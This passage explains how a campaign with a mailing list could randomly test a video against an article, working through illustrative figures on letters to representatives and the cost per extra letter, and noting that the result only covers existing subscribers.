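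A campaign with a large mailing list could run a simpler experiment to compare formats by both cost and behaviour. It could send a video to 10,000 randomly chosen subscribers and an article with the same request to another 10,000. If 300 people who got the video and 240 who got the article wrote to their representative, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the video cost $6,000 more to make, each additional letter would have cost $100, and the campaign could decide whether a letter is worth that much. Each further mailing of the same video would lower that cost. The result would apply only to existing subscribers, so the campaign would need a separate test, perhaps with paid adverts, to learn how strangers respond.
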